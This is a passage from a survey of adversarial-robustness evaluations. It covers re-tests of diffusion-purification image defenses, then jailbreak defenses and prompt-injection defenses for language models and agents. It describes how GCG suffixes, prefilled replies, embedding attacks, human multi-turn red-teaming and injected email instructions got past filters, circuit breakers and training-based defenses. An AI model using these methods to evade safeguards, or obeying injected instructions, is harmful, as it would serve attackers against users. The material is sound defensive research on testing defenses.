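$$\text{majority-vote robustness} = 1 - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{MV}_K(x_j) \ne y_j\big].$$

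DiffHammer reported a worst-case robustness for DiffPure of 36.91% under an ordinary gradient attack and 22.66% under its own attack. The paper assumed that some of an image's random purifications are vulnerable and others are not, and that gradients from the resistant ones mislead the attacker. Kassis and colleagues found a simpler problem in the code, which stored images from a purification with short steps but computed gradients as if the steps had been longer. With correct gradients, the ordinary attack lowered DiffPure's robustness to 17.19%, below what DiffHammer had achieved.

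Corrected gradients also helped DiffHammer, which reached 10.16%. Kassis and colleagues attribute differences of this size to chance. That conclusion seems hasty, because the gap is 18 of their 256 images, somewhat more than chance would usually produce. Under a majority vote, however, the two attacks left 38.28% and 39.45%, a difference of three images.

The number of copies makes a large difference to the vote. The table gives Kassis and colleagues' results for the larger WideResNet on CIFAR-10.

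| Purified copies | DiffPure, worst case | DiffPure, majority vote | GDMP, worst case | GDMP, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.16% | 35.16% | 8.59% | 8.59% |
| 10 | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| 128 | 17.58% | 47.72% | 5.47% | 32.81% |

DiffPure's worst-case figure did not fall further between 10 and 128 copies, so DiffPure seems to classify about one attacked image in six correctly in nearly every purification. Its majority-vote figure rose, even though the attack with 128 copies also had more accurate gradients. The 30-point gap between the two figures comes mainly from images that DiffPure usually, but not always, classifies correctly.

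### How many chances the attacker gets

The 17.19% needs careful interpretation because the attacker gets far more than ten chances in this test. Kassis and colleagues check all ten purified copies at every step of the attack, for up to 100 steps, and stop at the first failure. An image may therefore have to survive 1,000 random purifications, ten for each of 100 slightly different versions.

BPDA is a poor attack on diffusion purifiers, and Kassis and colleagues found that DiffPure's robustness under it was 72.27% by majority vote but 32.81% in the worst case. Much of that gap must come from repeated chances. DiffPure sometimes misclassifies even unattacked images, and its clean accuracy on a single purification was 89.06%. A worst-case score for clean images, with the same number of chances, would show how much of the damage is due to the attack, but Kassis and colleagues measured clean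 accuracy on one purification only.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, warn that counting an attack as successful the first time it causes a misclassification overstates its strength. They instead run the attack to its end with exact gradients, save the final image, and test it separately. For the test, they purify the image 50 more times with fresh noise, average the classifier's scores for each class, and take the class with the highest average as the prediction. An adversarial example that succeeded once by luck will usually fail this test.

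DiffPure's robust accuracy on 510 CIFAR-10 images was 42.75% when tested this way, compared with 45.69% with a single purification. The averaged figure also varied less between trials. In three trials on the same 60 images, a single purification gave robust accuracies of 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33%, while averaging over 50 purifications gave 55.00%, 56.67% and 58.33%.

Du and colleagues then applied the procedure to older attacks. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 61.57% against DiffAttack, compared with the 46.88% that Kang and colleagues had reported, and 50.59% against an attack using surrogate gradients. Against an attack using adjoint gradients, tested on a smaller sample of 100 images, it was 91.67%, barely below the 93.33% that DiffPure scored on the same images without an attack. If that result holds on more images, the adjoint attack hardly worked, and some of its successes in DiffPure's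 original evaluation may have been due to chance in the purification.

Once testers average over the randomness, their results agree quite well. Kassis and colleagues found 39.45% with ten votes and 47.72% with 128, Du and colleagues found 42.75%, and Li and colleagues found an average of 45.83% over three runs. The groups used different code and two classifiers, and with 256 images a score near 40% has a margin of error of about six points. Against the attacks tried so far, DiffPure therefore seems to score somewhat above 40% on CIFAR-10 under this limit.

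The ImageNet results are similar but less certain. DiffPure with a WideResNet-50-2 originally had a reported robust accuracy of 44.39%. Kassis and colleagues measured 29.69% with eight votes, and Du and colleagues measured 34% on only 100 images.

Which figure matters depends on how someone uses the purifier. If a filter purifies each message once and the sender can keep trying, the worst-case figure is closer to what its operator should expect. If the operator can purify several copies of each message, the majority-vote figure is more relevant. Extra copies add little time at first. On an A100 graphics processor, purifying a CIFAR-10 image took 5.29 seconds for one copy, 6.54 seconds for ten and 26.53 seconds for 128.

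### A different limit on the attacker

Kassis and colleagues also report robust accuracy close to zero, even with a majority vote. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 2.73% and 3.13% with the two WideResNets on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet. GDMP's was at most 0.39%.

These numbers come from a different threat model. The attack makes smooth changes that extend across neighboring pixels, which purification noise hides less well than pixel-by-pixel changes. It limits LPIPS, a neural-network estimate of how different two images look to people, and does not cap how far a pixel value may move. Kassis and colleagues took their LPIPS threshold from earlier work and published sample images, but ran no new study with human viewers. The results do not show that DiffPure fails completely against pixel changes of 8/255, and they are not directly comparable with the 39.45%.

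The re-tests bear on DiffPure's claimed advantage against unfamiliar attacks. Using corrected gradients, Kassis and colleagues found that the pixel-moving attack from DiffPure's original evaluation also defeated a majority vote on CIFAR-10, although it visibly damaged the images on ImageNet. The smooth attack succeeded even when DiffPure was placed in front of an adversarially trained classifier, reducing accuracy to 0.78%.

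### What the theorem needs

*DiffBreak* also offers a theoretical reason for these failures. Kassis and colleagues argue that a diffusion model's trained network is an imperfect approximation, so it does not always point toward more probable images, and an attacker can look for inputs on which it goes wrong. According to their theorem, a gradient attack through the whole defense "optimizes the entire reverse diffusion process" and so turns the purifier into a source of adversarial images. Defenders had argued that an attack should not survive purification because a diffusion model almost never produces an image unlike its training data, but that argument assumes the network always points toward more probable images.

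The proof establishes less than this. Write $P(x, z)$ for the image that purification returns when the random noise is $z$, and $M_y$ for the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. If the networks are smooth, then

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_z\big[1 - M_y(P(x,z))\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[\nabla_x M_y(P(x,z))\big] \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\nabla_x M_y(P(x,z_n)).$$

The left side is the direction in which the chance of an error rises fastest. The right side is the average that an attacker computes with EOT, and its variance shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. An attacker with exact gradients and enough samples therefore moves in the right direction. This is a sound justification for EOT. (The theorem speaks of the attacker optimizing the network's weights, but the weights never change. Only the input does.)

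The same equation holds for every smooth purifier, including a perfect one. A perfect purifier would return the same clean image for every permitted change to it, so the gradient would be zero and the attack would fail. Concluding that purification fails also requires evidence that the attacker's limit allows inputs that usually cause errors, and that gradient steps can reach them. In the experiments, the attack found such inputs for many images but not all. DiffPure with 128 votes classified 92.19% of clean images correctly and 47.72% of attacked ones.

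Kassis and colleagues also infer that special-purpose attacks such as DiffAttack are unnecessary once the gradients are exact. The theorem doesn't prove this, because two attacks can follow correct gradients of different objectives and reach different results. Their experiments are better evidence. DiffAttack rebuilt with exact gradients matched the ordinary attack on DiffPure in the CIFAR-10 vote. On ImageNet with a vision transformer, it did worse, leaving 42.21% accuracy compared with 32.81% for the ordinary attack.

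### The results side by side

The table compares the main re-tests with the original claims, all on CIFAR-10. A dagger (†) marks a score based on several purifications per image, which is not directly comparable with the original single-purification claim. A double dagger (‡) marks a score that also uses a different limit on the attacker.

| Defense and claim | Re-test | Cause of the inflated score | Robustness left |
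|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, 70.64% | Lee and Kim | Adjoint gradients | 46.84% |
| DiffPure, 70.64% | Kang and colleagues | Weak signal through a long chain of steps | 46.88% (61.57%† when Du and colleagues re-checked it) |
| DiffPure, 71.29% | Li and colleagues | Approximate gradients | 45.83% |
| DiffPure, 71.29% | Kassis and colleagues | Inaccurate gradients and a single purification | 17.19%† worst case; 39.45%† majority of 10 |
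| DiffPure, 70.64% | Du and colleagues | Approximate gradients and uncontrolled randomness | 42.75%† average of 50 |
| DiffPure, 71.29% | Kassis and colleagues | Tests limited to capped pixel changes | 3.13%‡ majority of 128 |
| GDMP, 79.57% | Lee and Kim | BPDA in place of real gradients | 24.06% |
| GDMP, 79.57% | Kassis and colleagues | Missing guidance gradients and a single purification | 7.03%† worst case; 16.80%† majority of 10 |
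| MimicDiffusion, 92.67% | Kassis and colleagues | Missing guidance gradients and a single purification | 2.73%† worst case; 25.78%† majority of 128 |

### Testing purifiers in 2025 and 2026

Recent purification papers acknowledge the problem. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* notes the concern that randomness masks gradients and gives a false sense of robustness. *NADD* (2026), which proposes a purifier that amplifies the added noise, cites Lee and Kim's critique. The two latest re-tests give the most detailed instructions for testing a new purifier.

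Both papers call for exact gradients through the complete defense. For a guided purifier, those gradients must account for every way the input can affect the result. Kassis and colleagues verified their code by checking that each rerun step reproduced the stored image exactly. Du and colleagues compared their gradients with those from ordinary backpropagation and found differences of about one part in a million or less.

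The two groups differ on how to handle randomness. Kassis and colleagues want majority voting to become the standard, with ten copies as a practical default on CIFAR-10, 64 to 128 where security matters more than speed, and eight on ImageNet. Du and colleagues average over 50 fresh purifications of the saved adversarial example and also report the score from a single purification. Their method has the advantage that the noise used in the test played no part in choosing the image. Anyone with the saved images can also repeat the test without rerunning the attack.

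Lee and Kim's advice to prefer PGD to AutoAttack now looks less important. They had found a gap of nearly 17 points between PGD and the full AutoAttack. With exact gradients and fresh purifications, Du and colleagues measured 41.76% under PGD and 42.75% under AutoAttack's main gradient attack.

Computing time still limits these tests. A single DiffPure experiment took Du and colleagues nine days on a workstation with three small graphics processors. Testers therefore work with a few hundred images, too few to show that one purifier is better than another when their scores differ by only a few points.

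## Jailbreak defenses and their first breaks in 2024

Early jailbreak defenses reused ideas from image defenses by detecting attacks, cleaning the input, or training the model on attacks. Their developers mostly designed them to stop greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack that Andy Zou and others published in 2023. GCG uses a model's gradients to find a string of tokens, or word fragments, that an attacker can add to a harmful request to make the model likely to comply. The string usually looks like gibberish. The attacker needs a model's weights to run GCG, but the strings often work on other models. According to Harvard student Cakar's write-up of a lecture by Carlini, strings found on an open model worked on others 20% to 80% of the time.

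Text is harder to optimize than an image because an attacker can change a pixel value slightly but must replace a token outright, and has to try many replacements to find a good one. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) estimated that GCG takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than image attacks. They thought simple defenses might work better for language models than for image classifiers, though they warned that the weakness of text optimizers "may rapidly change". They cited DiffPure as a cleaning defense that made attacks computationally demanding, and described it as unbroken. Lee and Kim re-tested DiffPure the same year.

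### Filtering, rewriting and random changes

Jain and colleagues tested several simple defenses, including a filter for unusual text. The filter uses perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a prompt with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

$$\log \mathrm{PPL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

The perplexity filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold, because gibberish has high perplexity. On five small open models, it caught at least 99% of GCG prompts. It also rejected about 6% of ordinary prompts, and a version that checked short stretches of text separately rejected 9%.

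The team then tried an adaptive attack that searched for strings that had low perplexity and elicited harmful replies. The optimizer could not achieve both, and as the team put more weight on low perplexity, the success rate fell below that of harmful requests with no attack string. In the most successful variant, 32% of the strings got past the stricter filter. GCG had trouble producing natural text in this experiment, but an attacker might not, since people can write jailbreaks in plain English.

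Another defense used ChatGPT to paraphrase each prompt before it reached the model. This cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna, an open chatbot, from 79% to 5%, the same rate as with no attack, but lowered the quality of ordinary answers by roughly 10% to 15%. Jain and colleagues also showed that an attacker with access to the paraphrasing model's weights could make it copy the attack string unchanged. A milder defense, which randomly split tokens into smaller pieces, cut the success rate on Vicuna only to 52%. It also raised the model's compliance with harmful requests that contained no attack string from 6% to 11%.

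Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, relied on the fragility of GCG strings. Changing 10% of the characters in a string was often enough to push the attack's success rate below 1%. SmoothLLM therefore makes $N$ copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and collects the model's reply to every copy. A judge, $\mathrm{JB}$, gives each reply a 1 if it is harmful and a 0 if not, and the defense takes a vote:

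$$V = \mathbf{1}\Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathrm{JB}(\mathrm{LLM}(Q_j)) > \tfrac{1}{2}\Big],$$

where $Q_j$ is the $j$-th altered copy. The user receives one of the replies on the winning side. The procedure resembles a majority vote over purified images, and it likewise multiplies the cost of each answer.

SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate to below 1%, from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, Meta's open model. It did less well against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewording the request in ordinary language. It halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, although it cut the rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5.

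The paper also offers a guarantee. If each altered copy has a probability $\alpha$ of producing a harmless reply, the defense succeeds with probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

As with purified images, voting over more copies helps only if most of them give the right result, so the guarantee depends on $\alpha$. To calculate $\alpha$, Robey and colleagues assumed that an attack string stops working exactly when at least $k$ of its characters change. This roughly describes GCG strings, but an attacker can submit a prompt that tolerates more changes, such as a request in plain English, which usually still works with a few typos.

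Robey and colleagues tested SmoothLLM against an adaptive attack. The defense's random character changes have no gradient, so they ran GCG on a differentiable stand-in and tried the resulting strings on SmoothLLM. These strings worked no better than strings made for an undefended model, which they took as evidence of robustness. The result could equally mean that the stand-in approximated SmoothLLM poorly, since an attacker who knows the defense should do at least somewhat better than one who ignores it.

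### R2D2 and training against one attack

Adversarial training had held up better than most other image defenses, but Jain and colleagues found it impractical for language models because a single attack string could take hours to create. They instead trained on jailbreaks written by people, and the GCG attack still succeeded at least 95% of the time.

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, found a cheaper way. Their defense, R2D2, keeps a pool of 180 attack strings and uses GCG to update a few of them at each training step, so the attacks keep up with the model without starting again from nothing. For an attacked prompt $x$, the training minimizes two losses,

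$$L_{\text{away}} = -\log\big(1 - p_\theta(t \mid x)\big), \qquad L_{\text{toward}} = -\log p_\theta(r \mid x),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to a reply, $t$ is the compliant opening that the attacker wants and $r$ is a fixed refusal. A third loss, on ordinary conversations, keeps the model useful. Training a version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, took 16 hours on eight A100 graphics processors.

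The same paper introduced HarmBench, a test with 510 harmful requests, and used it to compare 18 attack methods on 33 models. GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against R2D2, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% against two Llama 2 models. R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike GCG, including PAIR, a related method called TAP, and prompts that contain examples of the behavior the attacker wants. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledged this and warned that developers may need to train against several different attacks. The inventors of circuit breakers later found the same pattern, with success rates against R2D2 of 7.8% for GCG, 59.9% for PAIR and 68.7% for a version of TAP.

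### RPO and the protective suffix

Robust prompt optimization (RPO) leaves the model alone and adds a short protective text after the user's prompt. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, chose this text with an optimizer much like GCG's, used for the opposite purpose. In simplified form, the problem is

$$\min_{p}\; L^{\text{safe}}(\tilde{x} + p), \qquad \tilde{x} = \arg\min_{x' \in A(x)} L^{\text{adv}}(x' + p).$$

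Here $p$ is the protective text and $A(x)$ contains jailbreak versions of a harmful request $x$. The loss $L^{\text{adv}}$ is low when the model is likely to comply, and $L^{\text{safe}}$ is low when it is likely to refuse. The method finds the jailbreak that works best against the current protective text, adjusts the text to restore the refusal, and repeats. It works like adversarial training, except that it changes only the protective text.

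Zhou and colleagues optimized RPO's defensive text against GCG, PAIR and a set of handwritten jailbreaks, then tested it against the same three kinds of attack on JailbreakBench, a collection of 100 harmful requests. PAIR's success rate fell from 50% to 6% on GPT-4 and from 82% to 16% on Vicuna. They also highlighted a rate of 0% on Llama 2, but PAIR had succeeded only 4% of the time on that model without any defense. RPO did poorly against handwritten jailbreaks on Vicuna, reducing their success rate only from 79% to 70%.

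The gains were much smaller on HarmBench, where the average success rate of six attacks on GPT-4 fell from 19.2% to 15.7%. PAIR's success rate fell only from 33.8% to 31.2%, even though PAIR was one of the attacks used to build the defense. Much of the difference from JailbreakBench must come from unfamiliar requests or from HarmBench's different way of judging replies.

Zhou and colleagues also tested attackers who could optimize with the protective text in place. PAIR's success rate on Vicuna rose from 16% to 20% and GCG's from 0% to 1%, while both stayed at 0% on Llama 2. But RPO had again been optimized to resist these same attacks, and according to the 2019 advice, testing against the training attack is not enough. The paper's theory does not establish protection against other attacks either. As printed, its lower bound on protection against an unknown attacker rises with the chance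 that this attacker is stronger than the one used in training, which contradicts the paper's explanation of the result.

On Vicuna, PAIR got past two older defenses, succeeding 81% of the time with a perplexity filter and 47% with SmoothLLM. Handwritten jailbreaks succeeded 79% of the time with the filter, the same rate as without it, and 64% with SmoothLLM.

### Circuit breakers

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse, but once an attack gets past the refusal, little stops the model from continuing. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to disrupt the harmful answer itself. Each layer of a language model produces an internal representation of the text so far, which is a long list of numbers. Circuit breakers change these numbers when the text turns harmful, so that the model can't continue coherently.

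The training uses harmful text $x_s$ and ordinary text $x_r$. If $h_0$ is the original model's representation and $h$ the new model's, the loss is

$$L = c_s \max\big(0, \cos(h(x_s), h_0(x_s))\big) + c_r \,\|h(x_r) - h_0(x_r)\|_2.$$

The cosine is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore pushes the representation of harmful text away from its original direction until the two are at right angles. The second term keeps the representation of ordinary text unchanged, and its weight grows during training. Zou and colleagues hoped the method would stop attacks not yet invented, because it targets harmful output rather than a particular kind of prompt.

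The circuit-breaker paper tested its defense against GCG, PAIR, TAP, handwritten jailbreaks, translation into other languages, and AutoDAN, which automatically generates readable jailbreaks. It also tested prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's reply, and two attacks that directly alter the model's internal numbers. Averaged over these attacks and plain harmful requests, circuit breakers reduced compliance from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B. Another model, Cygnet, combined circuit breakers with other techniques and had a compliance rate of 0% on every test but one.

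Circuit breakers lowered standard benchmark scores by less than 1% and raised the share of ordinary user requests that Llama 3 refused from 2.2% to 6.2%. Several of the attacks optimized their inputs against the defended model, but none was adapted to how circuit breakers work. Zou and colleagues claimed protection only for conversations with a single user message.

### An attack tailored to each model

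Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) broke R2D2 with an attack built around its particular weaknesses. Their paper, *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (ICLR 2025), used a handwritten prompt for each model and, where possible, an automated search for text to add to it. They adapted the method to the model but not to the individual request. R2D2 was especially sensitive to prompts containing an example of the behavior the attacker wanted. HarmBench had included attacks of that general kind, but only in a standard form.

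With the tailored prompt and the search, the attack succeeded on all 50 harmful requests. The best earlier figure for R2D2 was 61%, though on different requests. Andriushchenko and colleagues counted an attempt only if GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the reply the highest possible score for harmfulness. They reached 100% on more than a dozen other models too, including versions of Llama, GPT and Claude, but no single method worked on all of them. (They noted that the judge wrongly counted many replies from Claude 2.1 as harmful.)

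The attacks needed different kinds of access. The search needs the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens, but not gradients. Anyone can read these probabilities from an open model such as R2D2, and OpenAI's API returned some of them. Anthropic's API did not, but it let developers write the beginning of Claude's reply, which was enough to jailbreak most Claude models. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the team reused a prompt found on GPT-4 Turbo. Most of the Claude results therefore depend on an API feature that an ordinary chat window need not offer.

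According to a 2024 revision of the SmoothLLM paper, the defense reduced the success rate of Andriushchenko and colleagues' search attack to near zero. This does not show that SmoothLLM resists adaptive attacks, because they had tailored the attack to undefended models, not to SmoothLLM.

### An attack on embeddings

*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) re-tested circuit breakers about a month after they became public, using one of the attacks from the original paper. The attack changes embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model converts tokens into before processing them. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can replace these lists with any numbers, including ones that match no real token. The attacker can therefore optimize text as easily as an image, with no limit ε on the size of the change.

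The original success rates for this attack were 15.7% on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama 3. Schwinn and Geisler thought these figures were suspiciously low, because an attack that can change an image without limit should always succeed. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues had listed the failure of such attacks as a symptom of obfuscated gradients.

Schwinn and Geisler changed the optimizer and its starting point, without tuning either, and the attack's success rate rose to 57.2% on one model and 51.7% on the other. They then generated 20 replies to each request during the attack, instead of the one reply judged in the original test, and the success rate reached 100% on both models. As with diffusion purification, much of the apparent robustness came from giving the attacker a single chance. They checked by hand 20 of the replies scored as harmful and found one mistake, on a request for which other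 replies had succeeded.

The same attack also succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers, so the defense added no lasting protection against it. The result matters mainly for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because the attack requires entering arbitrary embeddings and users of a closed service can send only text. The 100% success rate therefore does not show that anyone could break circuit breakers through a chat window. Even for open-weight models, the practical danger is limited because, as Jain and colleagues had pointed out, someone with the weights can remove the safety training by further training. The attack is most useful for checking a defense's claims.

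### Human testers and longer conversations

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) separately tested whether a chat user could get past circuit breakers. The study hired experienced red-teamers, who worked through a chat window and could not see the model's internals or write its replies. It used 240 requests from HarmBench to test circuit breakers, Cygnet and two defenses based on other kinds of training, all built on Llama 3 8B.

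Up to three people tried each request, working separately for at most 30 minutes each. Reviewers checked the apparent successes, and a language model then screened the ones they approved. For comparison, Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks and counted a request as broken if any succeeded. The human testers still succeeded more often, by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points on the three defenses with open weights.

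The testers succeeded on 70.4% of requests against Cygnet, which they could reach only through its developer's interface. In the original paper, the automated attacks on text had all scored 0%. The setups differed, but not enough to explain so large a gap. Cygnet had resisted automated attacks better than plain circuit breakers, yet the testers broke it more often, so the automated scores did not rank the two defenses correctly. A successful attack on Cygnet took 16.5 minutes on average.

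Unlike the automated tests, the human test allowed longer conversations, used skilled people who could change tactics, and gave some requests to more than one person. About 92% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one message, which suggests that longer conversations mattered. But Li and colleagues did not limit any testers to a single message, so we can't tell how many attacks would have worked without the extra turns. The result does not contradict Zou and colleagues, who had restricted their claim to single-turn conversations, but that restriction excluded the way people normally use a chatbot.

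The same people often built and broke these defenses. Nathaniel Li and Zifan Wang, who worked on the human test, had helped create HarmBench, and Andriushchenko co-authored the circuit-breaker paper.

### The 2024 results and later tests

The table compares attack success rates from the main 2024 re-tests with the originally reported rates. Only the rows for the embedding attack use nearly the same test for both.

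| Defense | Original result | Re-test | What the re-test added | Access needed | New result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 5.9% under GCG | Andriushchenko and colleagues | A prompt and search tailored to the model | Next-token probabilities | 100% |
| Circuit breakers on Mistral | 15.7% under an embedding attack | Schwinn and Geisler | Better optimization and several replies per request | Full weights | 100% |
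| Circuit breakers on Llama 3 | 9.6% under an embedding attack | Schwinn and Geisler | Better optimization and several replies per request | Full weights | 100% |
| Cygnet | 0% under automated attacks on text | Li and colleagues | Human testers and several turns | Chat messages only | 70.4% |

These figures come from tests of small or since-replaced models against the attacks of the time. None of the three re-tests covered RPO, but *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) broke both RPO and circuit breakers with stronger adaptive attacks.

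Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) later studied defenses that work while a model is answering, such as filters and prompt changes. They ran nine jailbreak attacks on two newer small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Newer models refuse plain harmful requests more reliably, so they argue that a tester should measure what a defense adds to the model's own refusals. RPO's 0% on Llama 2 shows why, since the undefended model was already close to zero.

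In tests, good behavior on plain requests did not guarantee that a model would resist jailbreaks, and how much a defense helped depended heavily on the model and the attack. The tests also included models working as agents, which plan, store information and use tools before answering. A defense could block an agent's harmful final reply while the agent's plans, memory or tool use remained unsafe.

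## Prompt injection defenses and the limits of fixed benchmarks

The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection, where the attacker wrote a web page, file or message that the model reads on the user's behalf.

### Why a model obeys an email

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether an email is trying to sell something, and the email ends with a sentence telling the reader to answer no. A language model may follow that instruction, whereas a person would treat it as part of the email. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example to explain the problem. The application joins the question and the email into a single text, and the model predicts its answer from all of it. Labels can show where the email begins, but an attacker can imitate them because they are also text. Developers also train models to follow instructions, and ordinary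 training does little to teach a model to check where an instruction came from.

Safety training doesn't solve prompt injection, because an injected instruction may not be harmful in itself. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) give the example of a request to transfer fifty dollars, which is ordinary from the account holder but theft if it comes from a stranger's email.

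The StruQ paper compares prompt injection to an old flaw in telephone networks. Payphones sent control signals over the same line as the caller's voice, so callers could get free calls by playing a 2,600 Hz tone into the handset. Phone companies fixed this by giving the signals their own channel, and databases later solved a similar problem by accepting commands and data separately. A database's code enforces that separation every time, but a language model has to learn it from examples and may not apply it to every input.

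### How AgentDojo keeps score

Prompt injection matters most for agents, which can send messages or move money. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank. Its first version had 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 injection tasks, which are attacker goals such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same environment gives 629 test cases. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo now has more than 900 test cases.

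The benchmark puts the attack where an outsider could plausibly have written it, such as in the body of an email. After the agent finishes, ordinary code inspects the simulated accounts and the agent's answer. For user task $u$ and injection task $i$, let $A(u,i)$ be 1 if the agent carried out the attacker's goal, and let $T(u,i)$ be 1 if it completed the user's task without harmful side effects. Over the $N$ test cases,

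$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(u,i)} A(u,i), \qquad \text{utility under attack} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(u,i)} T(u,i).$$

AgentDojo also reports benign utility, the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a language model as the judge, because an injection that takes over the agent might take over the judge too.

Success rates differed greatly from this average on some tasks. In the Slack environment, where attackers control much of the text the agent reads, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time. One travel attack required the agent both to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and to email out the user's personal information. This attack never succeeded, although the agent often did one of the two.

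AgentDojo's main built-in attack is a fixed message telling the agent to do something else before the user's task. According to its documentation, testing a defense with only the built-in attacks is an unsuitable use of the benchmark, and the paper invites researchers to add adaptive attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that most defenses were still scored on fixed, handwritten injections.

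### Marking or repeating trusted text

Spotlighting, developed by Hines and colleagues at Microsoft, changes how outside text looks to the model. The simplest version puts special symbols before and after the text. Another replaces every space with a marker character, and a third encodes the whole text, for example in base64, which strong models can read. The system prompt tells the model not to follow any instructions in text marked this way. In the email example, the final sentence would carry the same marks as the rest of the message.

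The paper reported that spotlighting cut attack success from above 50% to below 2%. Placing markers between words cut the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 3.1% when summarizing documents and 8.0% when answering questions about them. Encoding lowered these figures to 0.0% and 1.8% but made GPT-3.5 much worse at its tasks, so the team recommended encoding only for stronger models. All 1,000 test documents contained variations on one simple attack, which tried to make the model reply with a particular keyword.

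*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that spotlighting with a marker every eight characters worked mainly by breaking up the tokens in phrases that trigger an injection, rather than by showing the model where text came from, as intended. The Google researchers expected this method to work poorly in some languages. Even switching to a different fixed test can remove most of spotlighting's benefit. Against AgentDojo's standard attack, Ma and colleagues measured a success rate of 51.7% on GPT-4o-mini with spotlighting and 58.6% with no defense.

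Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after each tool result, on the assumption that the model gives priority to the latest instruction. In the AgentDojo paper, Debenedetti and colleagues found that it reduced attack success on GPT-4o from 57.7% to 27.8% and raised benign utility from 69.0% to 85.5%, probably because it kept the agent focused on the task. They called it reasonable against their own attack but doubted that it would survive an adaptive one.

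### Training a model to ignore embedded instructions

StruQ aims to defend language models against prompt injection by separating instructions from data. Software places the user's question and any untrusted text, such as an email, in separate sections divided by reserved tokens. It deletes copies of those tokens from the untrusted text so that an attacker can't fake a boundary. The developers then train the model to ignore instructions in the data section. On Llama and Mistral models, StruQ cut the success rate of every handwritten attack tested to below 2%. It was less effective against optimized attacks. On Llama, it reduced the success rate of TAP from 97% to 9%, but that of GCG only from 97% to 58%, and its developers acknowledged that it was not fully secure.

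*SecAlign* (2024) trains the model on pairs of answers instead. For an input $x$ that contains an injection, the preferred answer $y_w$ responds to the user and the rejected answer $y_l$ obeys the injection. Let $r(y)$ be the log-probability that the model in training gives to an answer $y$, minus the log-probability that the original model gave it. Training minimizes

$$L = \log\!\left(1 + e^{-\beta\,[\,r(y_w) - r(y_l)\,]}\right),$$

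where $\beta$ is a positive constant. The loss falls as the model comes to favor the preferred answer more strongly than the original model did. SecAlign's inventors did not consider it a complete solution to prompt injection.

When Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied SecAlign to larger models for *Meta-SecAlign*, they found that the models learned to ignore the last instruction they read, whoever wrote it, because SecAlign had put its simulated injections at the end of the data. In AgentDojo, the last instruction was often the user's own request. A version of Llama 3.3 70B trained this way frequently returned nothing, which kept its attack success rate at 0% but also meant that it completed only 15.5% of user tasks.

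Meta SecAlign puts about half of the simulated injections at the beginning of the data and uses the original model's own answers as training examples. Benign utility on AgentDojo rose from 59.8% for the undefended model to 84.5%, and attack success fell from 14.7% to 1.9%. The defense still depends on the application labeling all outside text as data and on the training carrying over to attacks unlike the simulated ones.

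### Detectors and hidden checks

A detector is a separate program that screens outside text before the agent reads it. PIGuard, Protect AI's detector and Meta's PromptGuard are small language models trained to classify text, while Model Armor is a commercial screening service from Google. Detectors can work only if injected text looks different enough from ordinary text to tell the two apart without too many errors.

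In the AgentDojo paper, Protect AI's detector lowered attack success on GPT-4o to 8%. But because of false alarms, the agent completed the user's task in only 21.1% of the attacked cases, compared with 50.0% without the detector. PIGuard, which was designed to reduce false alarms, blocked every one of AgentDojo's fixed attacks on five models in Ma and colleagues' tests. With it, however, GPT-4o-mini completed only 43.9% of ordinary tasks, down from 66.7%. PromptGuard reduced task completion only slightly, but it blocked few attacks, leaving attack success at 54.2%.

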